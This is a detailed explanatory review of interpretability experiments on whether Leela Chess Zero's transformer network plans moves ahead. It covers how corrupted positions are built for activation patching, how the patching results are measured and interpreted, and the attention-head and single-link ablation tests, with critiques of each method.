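Cruz deals with the mixture by dividing the puzzles into sets and analysing each separately. Each set's label has one digit per move. The first move gets the digit 1. Each later move gets a new digit if it lands on a new square, or the earlier move's digit if it lands on the same square as an earlier move. The label depends only on which squares recur, so lines anywhere on the board can share it.

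| Set | A line that belongs to it | Target squares in order |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The running example: the knight lands on g6, a pawn takes it there, and the rook mates on h4 | g6, g6, h4 |
| 123 | White's queen gives check on h7, the king steps aside to f8, and the queen gives check again on h8 | h7, f8, h8 |
| 11223 | White's knight lands on g6 and the pawn from h7 takes it; White's rook runs up the open column to h8 and the king takes it; White's queen gives check from h3 | g6, g6, h8, h8, h3 |

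The last line contains two sacrifices in a row, on different squares. An M before the digits marks lines that contain a checkmate, and an N marks lines that do not, so the running example is M112. The labels ignore the squares that the pieces move from. Cruz split set 112 by those squares and found no significant difference.

This division is finer than the one between shared and different squares. Jenner and colleagues' "different" category combined lines of type 123 with lines of type 122, in which the 3rd move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found that patching the 3rd move's target square had the smallest effect in set 122, a larger one in 123 and the largest in 112. Averaging 122 with 123 hides the difference between them, and an average over all three sets depends heavily on the share of positions from 112.

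In set 111, all three moves land on the same square. A patch on that square cannot separate its role as the target of the 1st move from its role as the target of the 3rd, and Cruz leaves the set out of the comparison.

Puzzle length also matters. Jenner and colleagues grouped puzzles by their first moves, so a five-move line of type 11234 counted as 112. Cruz treats 112 and 11234 as separate types. Longer puzzles are less common in the dataset, and Cruz's results for three-move lines were close to those of Jenner and colleagues.

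Sorting the puzzles more finely leaves fewer in each set. Three moves allow five patterns, five moves allow 52, and seven allow 877, though many of these would rarely or never occur in a real game. Cruz reports only sets with about 50 or more puzzles, which leaves out the rarer patterns.

Cruz built a new set of about 2,200 puzzles with a looser filter to get enough seven-move lines. The weak model may give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and there is no condition on the probability it gives the opponent's reply. The seventh move must also land on a different square from the player's earlier moves, so that a patch can isolate it. The puzzles with the longest lines therefore have the weakest safeguard against simple heuristics, and the opponent's replies may be less forced. Seven-move results could differ from three-move results because of either of these changes, as well as because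 the move is further ahead.

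## Building the corrupted position

A patch changes only what differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so the choice of corrupted position determines much of what the test can find. If the vector on h4 is the same in both runs, copying it across changes nothing, even if the network's choice depends heavily on it.

Let $L$ be the log odds of the correct move, written as a function of the 64 vectors after some layer. Let $h_s$ be the clean vector on square $s$, and $h'_s$ the corrupted one. When the two are close, the patching effect is approximately

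$$E \approx -\,\nabla_{h_s}L\cdot(h'_s-h_s).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_s}L$ depends only on the clean run and describes how the log odds respond to a small change of the vector in any direction. The difference $h'_s-h_s$ depends on the corruption and sets the one direction in which the experiment measures this response. The formula is inaccurate for larger differences, but patching still has exactly zero effect wherever the two vectors agree.

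### The pawn on h6

In the running example, Jenner and colleagues changed only one square, h6. The rook mates from h4 by attacking the king along column h, so h6 must be empty in the clean position. The corruption must therefore have added a pawn there, because that is the only way their procedure can fill an empty square without changing any others.

With a pawn of either colour on h6, the line begins as before. The knight gives check on g6, the white queen still covers g8, and the pawn on h7 can take the knight. The rook can still go to h4, but the pawn on h6 now blocks its attack, so there is no checkmate and White is a knight down.

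The placement of this pawn determines what a patch on h4 can test. The rook can reach h4 in both positions, but what it achieves there differs. If the network represents only that the rook can reach h4, the representation is the same in both runs and the patch has no effect. To test whether the network represents the rook's route, an experimenter could instead add a pawn on g4, which blocks the rook's path to h4 along row 4.

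The two inputs differ only on h6, so any difference between the two h4 vectors in a middle layer must come from h6. Attention heads carry it to h4, either directly or through other squares.

### Large and obvious changes

An experimenter could make the knight sacrifice bad in many other ways, and most of them would be less useful.

| Change to the running example | What differs | What a patching effect could reflect |
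|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole board with another puzzle | Nearly all 64 squares | Almost anything, including which pieces stand where |
| Move the white knight away from f4 | The sacrifice is no longer a legal move | Basic knowledge of how pieces move |
| Add a black pawn on f7 | A second pawn attacks g6, and the queen no longer covers g8 | A rule about attacked squares |
| Add a pawn on h6 | The rook's attack from h4 no longer reaches the king | Information about column h or about the rook's later move |

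If the corrupted position is an unrelated puzzle, the vectors on b3, d4, f4 and h8 all change, and patching any of them may lower the probability of the knight move. In the online post accompanying Jenner and colleagues' paper, the lead author recalls that when the team patched with a random position from the dataset, many parts of the network seemed important, which did little to narrow the search. He says small manual edits that changed the best move in a "non-obvious" way gave much more useful results. He bases this on experience from the project and gives no measured comparison.

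The pawn on f7 is a small but obvious change. It lets Black take the knight with a different pawn, which keeps the h-file closed, and it opens g8 to the king. A network could score the knight move lower just because two pawns now attack g6, without representing any later moves. In that case, a large patching effect would show where the network represents attacked squares.

The pawn on h6 barely changes the immediate situation around g6, and the move fails only because of what happens two moves later. Jenner and colleagues wanted this kind of change because they reasoned that it should affect look-ahead but have little effect on shallow heuristics.

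### From a few hundred candidates to one

Finding such changes by hand for 22,500 puzzles would take far too long, so the researchers automated the work. For each clean position, they generate candidates by making exactly one of the following changes:

- add a pawn of either colour on an empty square;
- remove a pawn;
- move one piece other than a pawn to any empty square, however far away.

They dropped illegal positions, such as those in which the player to move is already attacking the enemy king. A typical position yields a few hundred candidates. They didn't move pawns or add other pieces, because the three permitted changes almost always produced a suitable corruption and excluding other changes kept the number of candidates manageable.

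Most candidate corruptions move a piece other than a pawn. In a position with ten pawns, eight other pieces and 46 empty squares, there are 8 × 46 = 368 ways to move a piece, at most 92 ways to add a pawn and ten ways to remove one, before dropping illegal positions. The corruption in a given puzzle alters one square if it adds or removes a pawn and two if it moves a piece.

A candidate then has to pass three tests:

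1. The full network gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
2. The weak model's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
3. The position does not become much better for the player to move. The full network also estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the probability of a win minus that of a loss may rise by at most 0.1.

The test on the full network ensures that there is a difference between the two runs to measure. If the original move were still good after the change, the network would rate it similarly in both runs, and patching would probably have little effect.

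The weak-model test removes obvious changes. A fall of 0.2 in log odds takes a probability of 5% down to about 4.1%. Over the same pair of positions, the full network's log odds must fall by at least 2.2, eleven times as much. Jenner and colleagues say that the candidates this test rejects often include an enemy pawn that directly attacks the target square, like the pawn on f7. The test also rejects any change that makes the original move illegal, because the weak model's probability for that move drops to zero.

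The test on the evaluation screens out changes that make a different move better without spoiling the original one. Suppose the change puts Black's queen on a square where White can capture it for free. The network might then rate the capture above the original move, even though nothing is wrong with that move. Patching would find information about the queen, which has no bearing on the line under study.

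This last safeguard can fail when the player is already clearly winning. If the win probability minus the loss probability is 0.95, it can't rise by more than 0.05, so even a corruption that offers the player a free queen would pass the check. Sandmann and colleagues found an average win probability of 63% in puzzles that the network solves, which suggests that many positions leave room for a rise.

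The researchers designed these tests in the same way as the puzzle filter, and they call the exact cutoffs somewhat arbitrary.

#### Picking the least visible change

Several candidates may pass all three tests. Jenner and colleagues choose the one that changes the weak model's move probabilities the least, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over moves, with average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

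$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)},$$

where a move with probability zero contributes nothing to its sum. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they have no move in common. It treats $P$ and $Q$ alike.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be awkward here because adding or moving a piece often makes some moves illegal. If a move has positive probability in the clean position and zero probability in the corrupted one, the divergence from clean to corrupted is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite because it compares each distribution with their average, which is positive wherever either distribution is.

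Suppose a position has only three legal moves and the weak model gives them the following probabilities. Move A is correct.

| Position | Move A | Move B | Move C | Divergence from the clean position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| First candidate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.006 |
| Second candidate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.093 |

For the first candidate, the average distribution is (0.10, 0.55, 0.35). The two sums in the formula are

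$$0.6\ln\frac{0.60}{0.55}+0.3\ln\frac{0.30}{0.35}\approx 0.0060,\qquad 0.5\ln\frac{0.50}{0.55}+0.4\ln\frac{0.40}{0.35}\approx 0.0058,$$

and half of their total is about 0.006. Move A contributes nothing, because its probability does not change. For the second candidate, the average is (0.10, 0.40, 0.50), the two sums are about 0.090 and 0.097, and the divergence is about 0.093.

Both candidates pass the weak-model test easily, since the log odds of move A stay the same. The procedure chooses the first because the second makes the weak model switch from move B to move C, which means the change must have some effect that a small network can detect.

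#### Puzzles without a usable corruption

Sandmann and colleagues used a similar procedure with two stricter conditions. The position must become worse for the player, with the win probability minus the loss probability falling by more than 0.1, and the divergence must be below 0.2. The original rules allow a corruption that leaves the evaluation unchanged, in which case the player may have lost one good move and gained another. Under the stricter rule the player must lose something. (For puzzles that the network gets wrong, where the correct move starts with a low probability, they also replaced the 10% limit with a fall of at least 1 in log odds.)

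They found a valid corruption for 20,670 of 23,601 solved puzzles, or 87.6%. In the remaining puzzles, every change they tried affected the full network too little, affected the weak model too much, or didn't worsen the position enough. The patched sample therefore leans towards puzzles where a small, inconspicuous change can spoil the solution.

It is also a problem if the altered square is a square of interest. If the corruption had put a pawn on h4, a large effect there in the early layers would only reflect the pawn. Following the original study, Sandmann and colleagues exclude puzzles where a corrupted square is also the target of a move in the principal variation. They also exclude some puzzles in which the target squares being compared coincide. These exclusions reduce the 20,670 solved puzzles to 12,080.

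### The missing move history

The original network's input includes the seven previous boards, which account for 91 of the 112 input values per square. For a clean puzzle, these boards come from a real game between people. The corrupted version with an extra pawn on h6 has no real previous boards, because no game led to it.

If the experimenter adds the pawn only to the current board, it will be missing from the earlier boards. If the experimenter also adds it to the earlier boards, it may occupy a square where another piece stood at the time, or block a move that one of the players made. Inventing a new history would change the encoding of many other squares, so the two runs would differ in more than the pawn, and patching would pick up those differences as well.

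Jenner and colleagues tried three makeshift histories: zeros, copies of the current board, and a sequence of legal positions with no real meaning. In most positions, the network's output hardly depended on which one they used. In some positions the output changed a lot, and they could not tell why. They mention that history might help because the opponent's last move makes current threats easier to recognise.

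Because of this unexplained sensitivity, they finetuned the network (trained it further) to ignore the history. The finetuned version matched the original on their puzzles and in games against it. Equal playing strength alone would not guarantee that the network still computes its moves the same way. They also report that some attention heads they had interpreted earlier still seemed to do the same job, but they describe this as anecdotal.

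Sandmann and colleagues kept the original network because it is the one people use. They downloaded each puzzle's source game from Lichess and replayed it up to the puzzle position, which gave every clean position its true history. For the corrupted position, they used the same history and edited only the current board, so the inputs to the two runs still differ only on the altered squares.

The drawback is that no legal move leads from the final board in the history to the edited one. The network might, for instance, process the new pawn on h6 as if the opponent had just played it there, and part of the patching effect could come from that. To check for such problems, Sandmann and colleagues repeated both the search for corruptions and the patching in two other ways. First, they filled all the history slots with the current board for both the clean and the corrupted position, as Leela normally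 does when a position has no history. Second, they used the finetuned network. Both gave the same qualitative results.

The original network also shows the patterns that Jenner and colleagues found, which partly answers the worry that finetuning created them.

### Does a subtle change require look-ahead?

The weak-model test shows that a particular small network barely responds to a change, but a larger network could respond to it without using look-ahead. For example, the larger network could have a rule that a knight sacrifice on g6 works only if the h-file is clear between the rook's landing square and the king. This rule uses only the present board, and it would make the network reject the sacrifice if a pawn stood on h6.

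The test is also easier to pass because the puzzle filter kept only puzzles that the weak model fails. On these puzzles, the weak model gives the knight sacrifice a low probability even when the sacrifice works, probably because nothing in its computation connects the sacrifice with a later mate. If so, blocking column h should not lower that probability further. A change can therefore pass the test even if the feature involved is very simple, such as whether a column is open.

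The weak model's design may matter too. Convolutional networks like this one mainly combine information from neighbouring squares and need several layers to relate distant ones, whereas the full network can connect any two squares in one layer. A small convolutional network might therefore fail to respond to a change only because the change is far from the pieces involved. The weak model also filters both the puzzles and the corruptions, so its quirks affect the experiment twice. A small transformer would make a useful second filter.

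Jenner and colleagues say that the filter targets whatever explains why the full network solves these puzzles and the weak model does not, which makes the mechanisms found "more likely to be related to look-ahead". Like the choice of puzzles, the filter does not rule out more elaborate heuristics.

#### An objection from the running example

A chess-playing reader, commenting on the post by Jenner and colleagues, argues that such heuristics would be enough. The network could first learn that the knight move is often good when the pieces stand roughly as they do here. It would sometimes play the move when it doesn't work, and further training would teach it the exceptions. The reader gives two examples of exceptions: a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's attack, and a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

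Both exceptions closely resemble the corruptions in the experiment, which can include moving a black bishop or knight from elsewhere on the board to d2 or g2. A network that had memorised these exceptions would respond to them, and it might well use the vector on h4 to do so, since its choice of move depends on whether the rook can safely mate from there. Pattern recognition should therefore produce the same patching results as look-ahead.

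The lead author replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the exception for these exact squares only, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn more generally that the pawn on h7 cannot leave its column without exposing the king, a rule that would also cover other captures on g6. He guessed that Leela's network lies somewhere in the middle. His main evidence was attention heads that seem to do the same job in many kinds of position. He also cited the probes, with less confidence.

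The reader answered that no sharp boundary is necessary, because results that fit one part of the range that is clearly pattern recognition cannot establish look-ahead. This seems right for the corruptions taken alone. The procedure for selecting them does not rule out a large network with many learned exceptions, and the reply depends on other experiments.

### Other ways to build the pair

Chess experts could make pairs that include exceptions a network is unlikely to have memorised. The bishop on d2 is a good starting point, because it can reach h6 only after the white knight leaves f4 and opens the diagonal. To recognise that the sacrifice fails, the network must account for a defence that White's own first move makes possible.

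Even so, a network could have learned this exception from examples. By the reader's argument, if no piece ever blocked such a mate in the training games, a network that relied on known patterns should still play the sacrifice, while one that worked through the moves should reject it. Leela's training data have an open licence, so researchers could search them for defences of this kind and build pairs around those that are rare or absent. In Go, researchers can use a natural version of an expert-made pair, in which a distant stone decides whether a long chase called a ladder succeeds.

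Expert pairs take a long time to make. The lead author says that some mechanisms required positions or corruptions with very specific properties, and that the team could make a few by hand but would have needed much longer for a large set.

**Several corruptions per position** would show how far a result depends on one particular change. Jenner and colleagues keep only the least visible candidate. In the running example, an experimenter could compare four ways of spoiling the same line:

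| Change | Why the sacrifice fails |
|---|---|
| Pawn on h6 | The rook's attack from h4 does not reach the king |
| Pawn on g4 | The rook cannot get to h4 |
| Black knight on g2 | Black can capture the rook on h4 |
| White queen moved away from b3 | The king can escape to g8 |

If the vector on h4 represents the rook's future move together with its consequences, patching it should have an effect after each of the first three changes. If only one change were tested, a small effect would be hard to interpret, because the vector could hold important information that the change didn't affect. After the queen moves, the main difference concerns g8, and the effect of patching h4 could be smaller even in a network that looks ahead. Cruz extends the corruption technique to more than one sequence of moves.

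Several corruptions would also allow a direct test of the weak-model filter. If the effect on h4 were just as strong for obvious changes as for subtle ones, the filter would add little to the evidence. An effect that appeared mainly for subtle changes would support the researchers' reason for using the filter.

Matched changes would separate the effect of a change's meaning from the effect of its location. The altered square, h6, is two squares from the target square, h4, on the same column. If some attention heads routinely spread information along columns, altering h6 would change the vector on h4 even if the network did not represent a rook move there. The comparison with other squares partly addresses this concern, because those squares include h5 and others close to h6.

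Adding or removing a white pawn on h2 would be a more direct control. Like the change on h6, it involves a pawn on the same column and at the same distance from h4, but it normally leaves the mate intact. An experimenter could copy the h4 vector from that run into the clean run and measure the log odds of the knight move. Any fall would reflect general sensitivity to disturbance at h4, and the experimenter could subtract it from the effect of the pawn on h6. The h2 change should have little effect under either look-ahead or a heuristic about open columns, so this control would help to rule out general damage but could not distinguish between those two explanations.

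## Patching one square at a time

Using the corrupted positions, Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time, covering all 64 squares and 15 layers, and averaged the fall in log odds over about 22,500 puzzles. The full sweep takes about 21.6 million patched runs. If the network looks ahead, patching the squares of later moves in the principal variation should have especially large effects.

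In the running example, the most important square changes with depth. In an early layer, the largest effect comes from patching h6, where the corrupted position has its extra pawn. In a middle layer it comes from h4, where the rook would give mate, and in a late layer from g6, where the knight lands. The averages over all puzzles follow the same order. The 3rd move's target square is important around layers 10 and 11 (layers are numbered 0 to 14), and after layer 12 the 1st move's target square matters most.

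### What the network's design already dictates

Any network built like this one would show the early and late stages in some form, because the two runs' inputs differ only on h6 and the knight move's score uses only the output vectors on f4 and g6.

The importance of h4 in the middle layers does not follow from the network's architecture. Any attention head can connect any two squares, so a single layer could carry information about the pawn straight from h6 to g6. A network that had merely learned "this sacrifice fails if something stands on h6" could work that way, without h4 playing any special part. In the online post by Jenner and colleagues, the lead author says the team expected the early and late effects because of the architecture and was much more surprised by the middle one.

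Jenner and colleagues repeated the test with the network's other output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. This head compresses the vector on each square to 32 numbers and processes all 64 squares together, so its design gives g6 no special role. They measured the fall in the log odds of a win and found broadly the same results, which they plot as curves without giving numerical values. The two heads share the same 15 layers, so this checks the choice of output measure but is not an independent test of the network.

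### The comparison with other squares

In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%.

For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the 1st move's target, the 3rd move's target and the corrupted square. That leaves 61 squares, or 60 if the corruption moved a piece. They then averaged these maxima over the puzzles. This average is 0.55 ± 0.01 in layer 10, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

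A maximum is a demanding baseline because the researchers specify the 3rd move's target square in advance but compare it with whichever of the 61 squares has the largest effect. Taking the largest of many effects raises the baseline even if none of those squares matters. For example, if patching each of the 61 squares shifted the log odds by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.24, the largest shift would average about 0.55.

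The maximum also limits the average effect of any one square in the group. The enemy king's square, for example, is almost always one of the 61, so patching it in layer 10 can't have an average effect much above 0.55. The network is therefore probably not equally sensitive to every square near the action.

Even so, the baseline compares squares of unequal tactical importance. The combination succeeds on the 3rd move's target square, often with a capture or a check, and the corruption was chosen because it makes the combination fail. Most of the other 61 squares play little part in it. Taking the maximum doesn't solve this, because a position may contain no other square that matters as much. A heuristic about open columns and exposed kings could also make h4 more important than the rest of the board.

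A matched control would patch a square that is just as important to the tactics but is not a target in the best line. One candidate is the target of a tempting 3rd move that fails. If patching that square had a much smaller effect than patching the correct 3rd move's target, general tactical importance would be a less plausible explanation for the larger effect.

### How large an effect of 1.88 is

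The published selection thresholds imply a gap of at least $\ln 9$, about 2.2, between the clean and corrupted log odds. An effect of 0.55 is about 25% of this minimum, and an effect of 1.88 is about 85%, but their shares of the actual average gap must be smaller because most puzzles exceed the minimum. If the probability fell from 80% to 3%, the gap would be about 4.9, and an effect of 1.88 would be 39% of it. Patching the corrupted square before the first layer reproduces the whole gap, so anyone who reruns the experiment can measure the average gap directly.

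The effect also varies widely between puzzles. The ± 0.04 is two standard errors of the mean, so one standard error is about 0.02. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of puzzles gives a standard deviation of about 3 for 22,500 puzzles, or about 2.2 if exclusions like those of Sandmann and colleagues reduced the number to about 12,000. Both exceed the mean. For instance, an effect of 5 in one third of the puzzles and 0.3 in the rest would give a mean of about 1.9 and a standard deviation of 2.2.

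Such a spread would fit the lead author's statement in the post that the 3rd move's target square doesn't matter in every puzzle, but does in "a striking fraction". The figure of 1.88 should therefore not be read as the effect in a typical puzzle. The small error bars also cover only sampling error, and Jenner and colleagues warn that unknown systematic errors could be much larger.

The size of the average also depends on the puzzle filter. According to the post, the team first got promising but very noisy results on ordinary tactics puzzles, often with small effects, and the results became cleaner once they discarded the puzzles that the weak model could solve. So although the researchers say they did not tune the thresholds on interpretability results, they seem to have decided to filter with a weak model after seeing noisy ones. The effect on the filtered puzzles is no less real, but this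 is another reason not to expect an effect of 1.88 in other positions.

### Puzzles with and without a shared target square

Jenner and colleagues report qualitatively similar curves for puzzles whether or not the first two moves land on the same square, but the effects are generally much stronger when they do, as in the running example.

The paper does not state the two averages in its text, but the overall figure limits them. Let $s$ be the average effect in layer 10 when the squares coincide and $d$ the average when they differ. If the puzzles in the experiment have the same 83% share of coinciding squares as the whole dataset, then

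$$0.83\,s+0.17\,d=1.88.$$

If $d$ lies between zero and $s$, then $s$ lies between 1.88 and about 2.27. The effect in puzzles with a shared target is close to the overall average, but the effect in puzzles where the opponent replies on another square could be anywhere from zero to 1.88. The average is therefore weak evidence about the effect in those puzzles.

The network may process sacrifices in a special way, as the researchers suggest, but the difference could also come from the moves themselves. Only the later rook move justifies White's knight sacrifice, so once the patch removes the network's information about the rook move, little else favors the sacrifice. A first move that loses nothing may look good for other reasons, such as attacking a piece, and would then keep more of its probability after the patch.

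### No matching effect for the opponent's reply

Patching has not shown that the 2nd move's target square matters, even though a player calculating the knight sacrifice has to consider Black's capture before reaching the rook move. In most of the puzzles, patching can't isolate the 2nd move's target, because it is the same square as the 1st move's. In the remaining 17%, it is one of the "other squares", and Jenner and colleagues found no important role for it. Cruz analysed each type of line separately and also found none in which a distinct 2nd move had a significant direct effect.

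Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations:

- The opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may need little computation to take it into account.
- Hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse. If the network overlooked a strong defence, it would rate the first move at least as highly as before, and the log odds would not fall.

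The corrupted positions suggest another explanation, since patching can only detect differences between the two runs. In the running example, Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn, whether or not there is a pawn on h6. A vector that represented this reply could therefore be the same in both runs, and copying it would change nothing. The selection rules don't require the corruption to change the opponent's reply, so many other puzzles may have the same limitation. A better test would use puzzles with distinct target squares and corruptions that change the best reply.

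There is some evidence that the network does represent the reply. Cruz trained probes on lines in which all the target squares differ, and the probes identified the squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. However, probes on a randomly initialised network also did notably better on the first and second moves than on later ones, so part of this accuracy may come from how predictable those moves are from the board alone. The 2024 paper's lead author also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team never tested this systematically.

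The missing effect is therefore weak evidence against look-ahead. But the patching results support a narrower claim than "the network represents the whole line", because patching has a large effect for the player's later move and none for the reply that leads to it.

### Little effect on source squares

The squares that pieces leave (f4 for the knight and d4 for the rook in the running example) also matter much less than the squares where they land. The baseline already implies this for the 3rd move, because its source square is one of the 61 other squares in most puzzles, so its average effect in layer 10 can't be much above 0.55.

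Cruz checked whether averaging over different arrangements of source squares might hide an effect. He took the puzzles of type 112, in which the first two moves share a target square and the 3rd lands elsewhere, and examined three subsets:

| Where the 3rd move lands | Example |
|---|---|
| On a square that none of the three pieces started from | The running example, where the rook lands on h4 |
| On the square the player's first piece left | The rook would land on f4 |
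| On the square the opponent's capturing piece left | The rook would land on h7 |

The effect of the source squares was not significant in any of the subsets.

The network must have learned in training to favour target squares, even for the move it is about to play, because the policy head's design does not account for this preference. A move's score depends on both its starting square and its target square, so a late patch on f4 could in principle change the knight move's score as much as a patch on g6.

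The original guess about where the network represents future moves was based on an analogy with the policy head. The results only partly match this analogy, because only target squares show a large effect.

### Repetitions of the experiment

Cruz reproduced the three-move results on nearly the same puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues, using new corruptions and the original network, also found that the 3rd move's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle to late layers. This effect shrinks after layer 11, as the 1st move's target square comes to have the larger effect.

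These repetitions make it unlikely that the pattern comes from one particular set of corruptions or from the finetuning. However, both build on the original code and use Lichess puzzles, the same basic method and versions of the same network, so an error in the shared code or a flaw in the method could affect all three studies.

A different kind of evidence about the timing comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who decoded a move from every layer and had the resulting players compete in a tournament. When each player always chose its top move, the rating rose only from 993 at layer 5 to 1117 at layer 11. It then reached 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Play improves sharply at about the depth where the important information shifts from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. This would be expected if that information helps the network choose its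 move, but the late layers also do much else that could improve play.

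## Patching attention heads and cutting single links

In the running example, the most important square changes from h4 to g6 at about layer 12. Within the network's 15 layers, only attention heads move information between squares, so if information about the rook's later move reaches g6, at least one head must carry it there. Jenner and colleagues looked for such heads by patching the output of each of the 360 heads, one at a time.

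One head had a much larger average effect than any other. It is head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12 for short, which is where the square-by-square results would place it. Jenner and colleagues repeated the test with the value head's estimate of a win. Intervening on L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, and they describe the head as just as important for this output as for the choice of move. (A head in the last layer, L14H3, mattered even more for the win estimate but did not stand out for the move.)

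If the effect on the move is also close to 0.5, it is only about a quarter of the 1.88 that comes from patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10. L12H12 is therefore probably not the only route for information out of that square, and the researchers say other heads may do the same job.

### Queries, keys and "backward in time"

An attention head computes three short vectors for each square: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query of one square and the key of another determine how much the first square reads from the second. The value is the content that it reads. If $h_i$ is the vector on square $i$, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's learned matrices, then, leaving out a constant scale factor,

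$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\big((W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)+m_{ij}\big),\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V h_j.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention entry with query $i$ and key $j$, $m_{ij}$ is the adjustment from smolgen, and $o_i$ is the head's output on square $i$. The softmax makes the 64 weights for each query square sum to one.

When g6 is the query and h4 the key, researchers say that g6 "attends to" h4, but the information travels from h4 to g6.

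Jenner and colleagues say that L12H12 moves information "backward in time", meaning backward in the order of moves on the board. The rook lands on h4 two moves after the knight lands on g6, so information sent from h4 to g6 goes from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. Within the network, the information still flows forward, from the input of layer 12 to its output.

### Cutting one link

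L12H12's entry from the 1st move's target (query) to the 3rd move's target (key) was often large. In 29.8% of puzzles (about 6,700 of 22,500), it was larger than all 4,095 other entries in the head. If the largest entry fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in only five or six puzzles.

A large weight shows that a lot of information moves from h4 to g6, but not that the network's choice depends on it. Jenner and colleagues tested this by setting the entry to zero, which removes the term $A_{ij}W_V h_j$ with $i$ = g6 and $j$ = h4 from the head's output and leaves every other weight unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, changing this one entry out of about 1.5 million attention entries lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%.

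The test uses no corrupted position, so its result doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the corruptions. It also rules out some heuristic explanations. The 3rd move's target varies between puzzles (here it is h4), yet the head often gives its largest weight to the right square. The first twelve layers must therefore already distinguish that square from the rest of the board. A single rule about column h could not do this, but a large set of learned patterns could, for example by marking squares from which a follow-up attack would work.

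#### The other 4,095 entries

Zeroing all the other entries in L12H12 at once had a much smaller effect than zeroing this one. This comparison is less demanding than it seems, because 4,032 of the 4,095 other entries have a query square other than g6 and so change the vectors on other squares. Only two layers remain after layer 12, so those changes have little opportunity to affect the score of a move to g6. A closer control would zero only the largest of the 63 other entries with g6 as the query square.

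The comparison rules out one simple explanation, that L12H12 matters because it gives g6 a general summary of the board. If that were true, removing 63 of the 64 sources for g6 should do more damage than removing one.

In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner, the paper's lead author, said that completely switching off another randomly chosen head also had a very small effect.

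#### Uneven effects

The 10% figure also means that cutting the link has an effect of 1.5 or less in up to 90% of puzzles. In the same interview, the lead author said that the effects across the experiments were often large where they occurred, but that some puzzles showed essentially none, even after filtering. The team looked at some of those puzzles by hand and thought the lack of an effect was reasonable in many cases, though he conceded that this might not convince readers.

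A small effect has several possible causes. Other heads may carry the same information to g6, other information may lead the network to rate the first move highly, or the network may not be looking ahead in that puzzle at all. Cutting one link at a time can't distinguish between these causes. Cutting the same link in several heads at once would test whether other heads carry the same information.

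Sandmann and colleagues repeated the single-link test on puzzles in which the network plays the wrong move, with qualitatively similar results.

### Heads that follow the pieces

A player considering the rook move also has to work out what the rook would do on h4. Jenner and colleagues looked for heads that might help with this and found many whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for instance, each square mostly attends to the squares a knight's move away. By inspecting attention patterns in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These 78 heads, out of 360 in total, are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

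In the published version, Jenner and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving out the other pieces. Few puzzles in their dataset begin with a king move. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and the network seems to use different heads for each. There are at most a handful of queen heads, and they suspect that the network handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

These *piece-movement heads* are not evidence of look-ahead. A network needs to relate squares in this way just to represent which pieces attack which now, and the input encoding already contains the squares reachable in one move. Testing for look-ahead means checking whether the network also uses the heads for a piece that has not yet arrived.

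#### Cutting the links out of the 3rd move's target

To test this, the researchers blocked what other squares read from the 3rd move's target square:

1. Identify the type of piece that makes the 3rd move.
2. In every head for that type, zero all the entries whose key is the 3rd move's target square.
3. Leave intact the entry through which the 3rd move's source square reads from the target, so that the network can still consider the move itself.

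In the running example, this would cut the links out of h4 in all 29 rook heads, except those to d4. The network could still register that the rook can go to h4, but not that a rook there would attack the king on h8. This puzzle only illustrates the procedure. The experiment used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the 3rd move would have consequences left to analyse.

The log odds of the network's top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because the intervention is far larger. For a rook move it zeroes 63 entries in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, at every depth of the network.

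The researchers ran two controls, and both had little effect:

- **Other piece types.** They cut the links out of the same square, but in heads for different pieces.
- **A random square.** They cut the links out of a square chosen at random.

The control with other piece types is more informative because it keeps the square fixed, so the general importance of h4 cannot explain the difference. The effect depends on how a rook's moves connect h4 to the rest of the board, although no rook stands on h4 yet.

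A heuristic could still explain the result, because a rule about whether column h is clear would also need the rook-type connection between h4 and h8.

The intervention may also block information other than consequences. Row 4 is a rook line, so the rook heads connect h4 with e4, f4 and g4. Cutting those links could disturb information about whether the rook's path will be clear. It could also block a direct route to f4, the knight's starting square, which the network uses to score the knight move. In some puzzles, part of the measured effect may therefore come from information passing back to the first move. Jenner and colleagues say that the piece-movement heads probably serve many simpler functions, and that many heads involved in look-ahead probably do not specialise in one piece.

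### Sacrifices, other lines and checkmates

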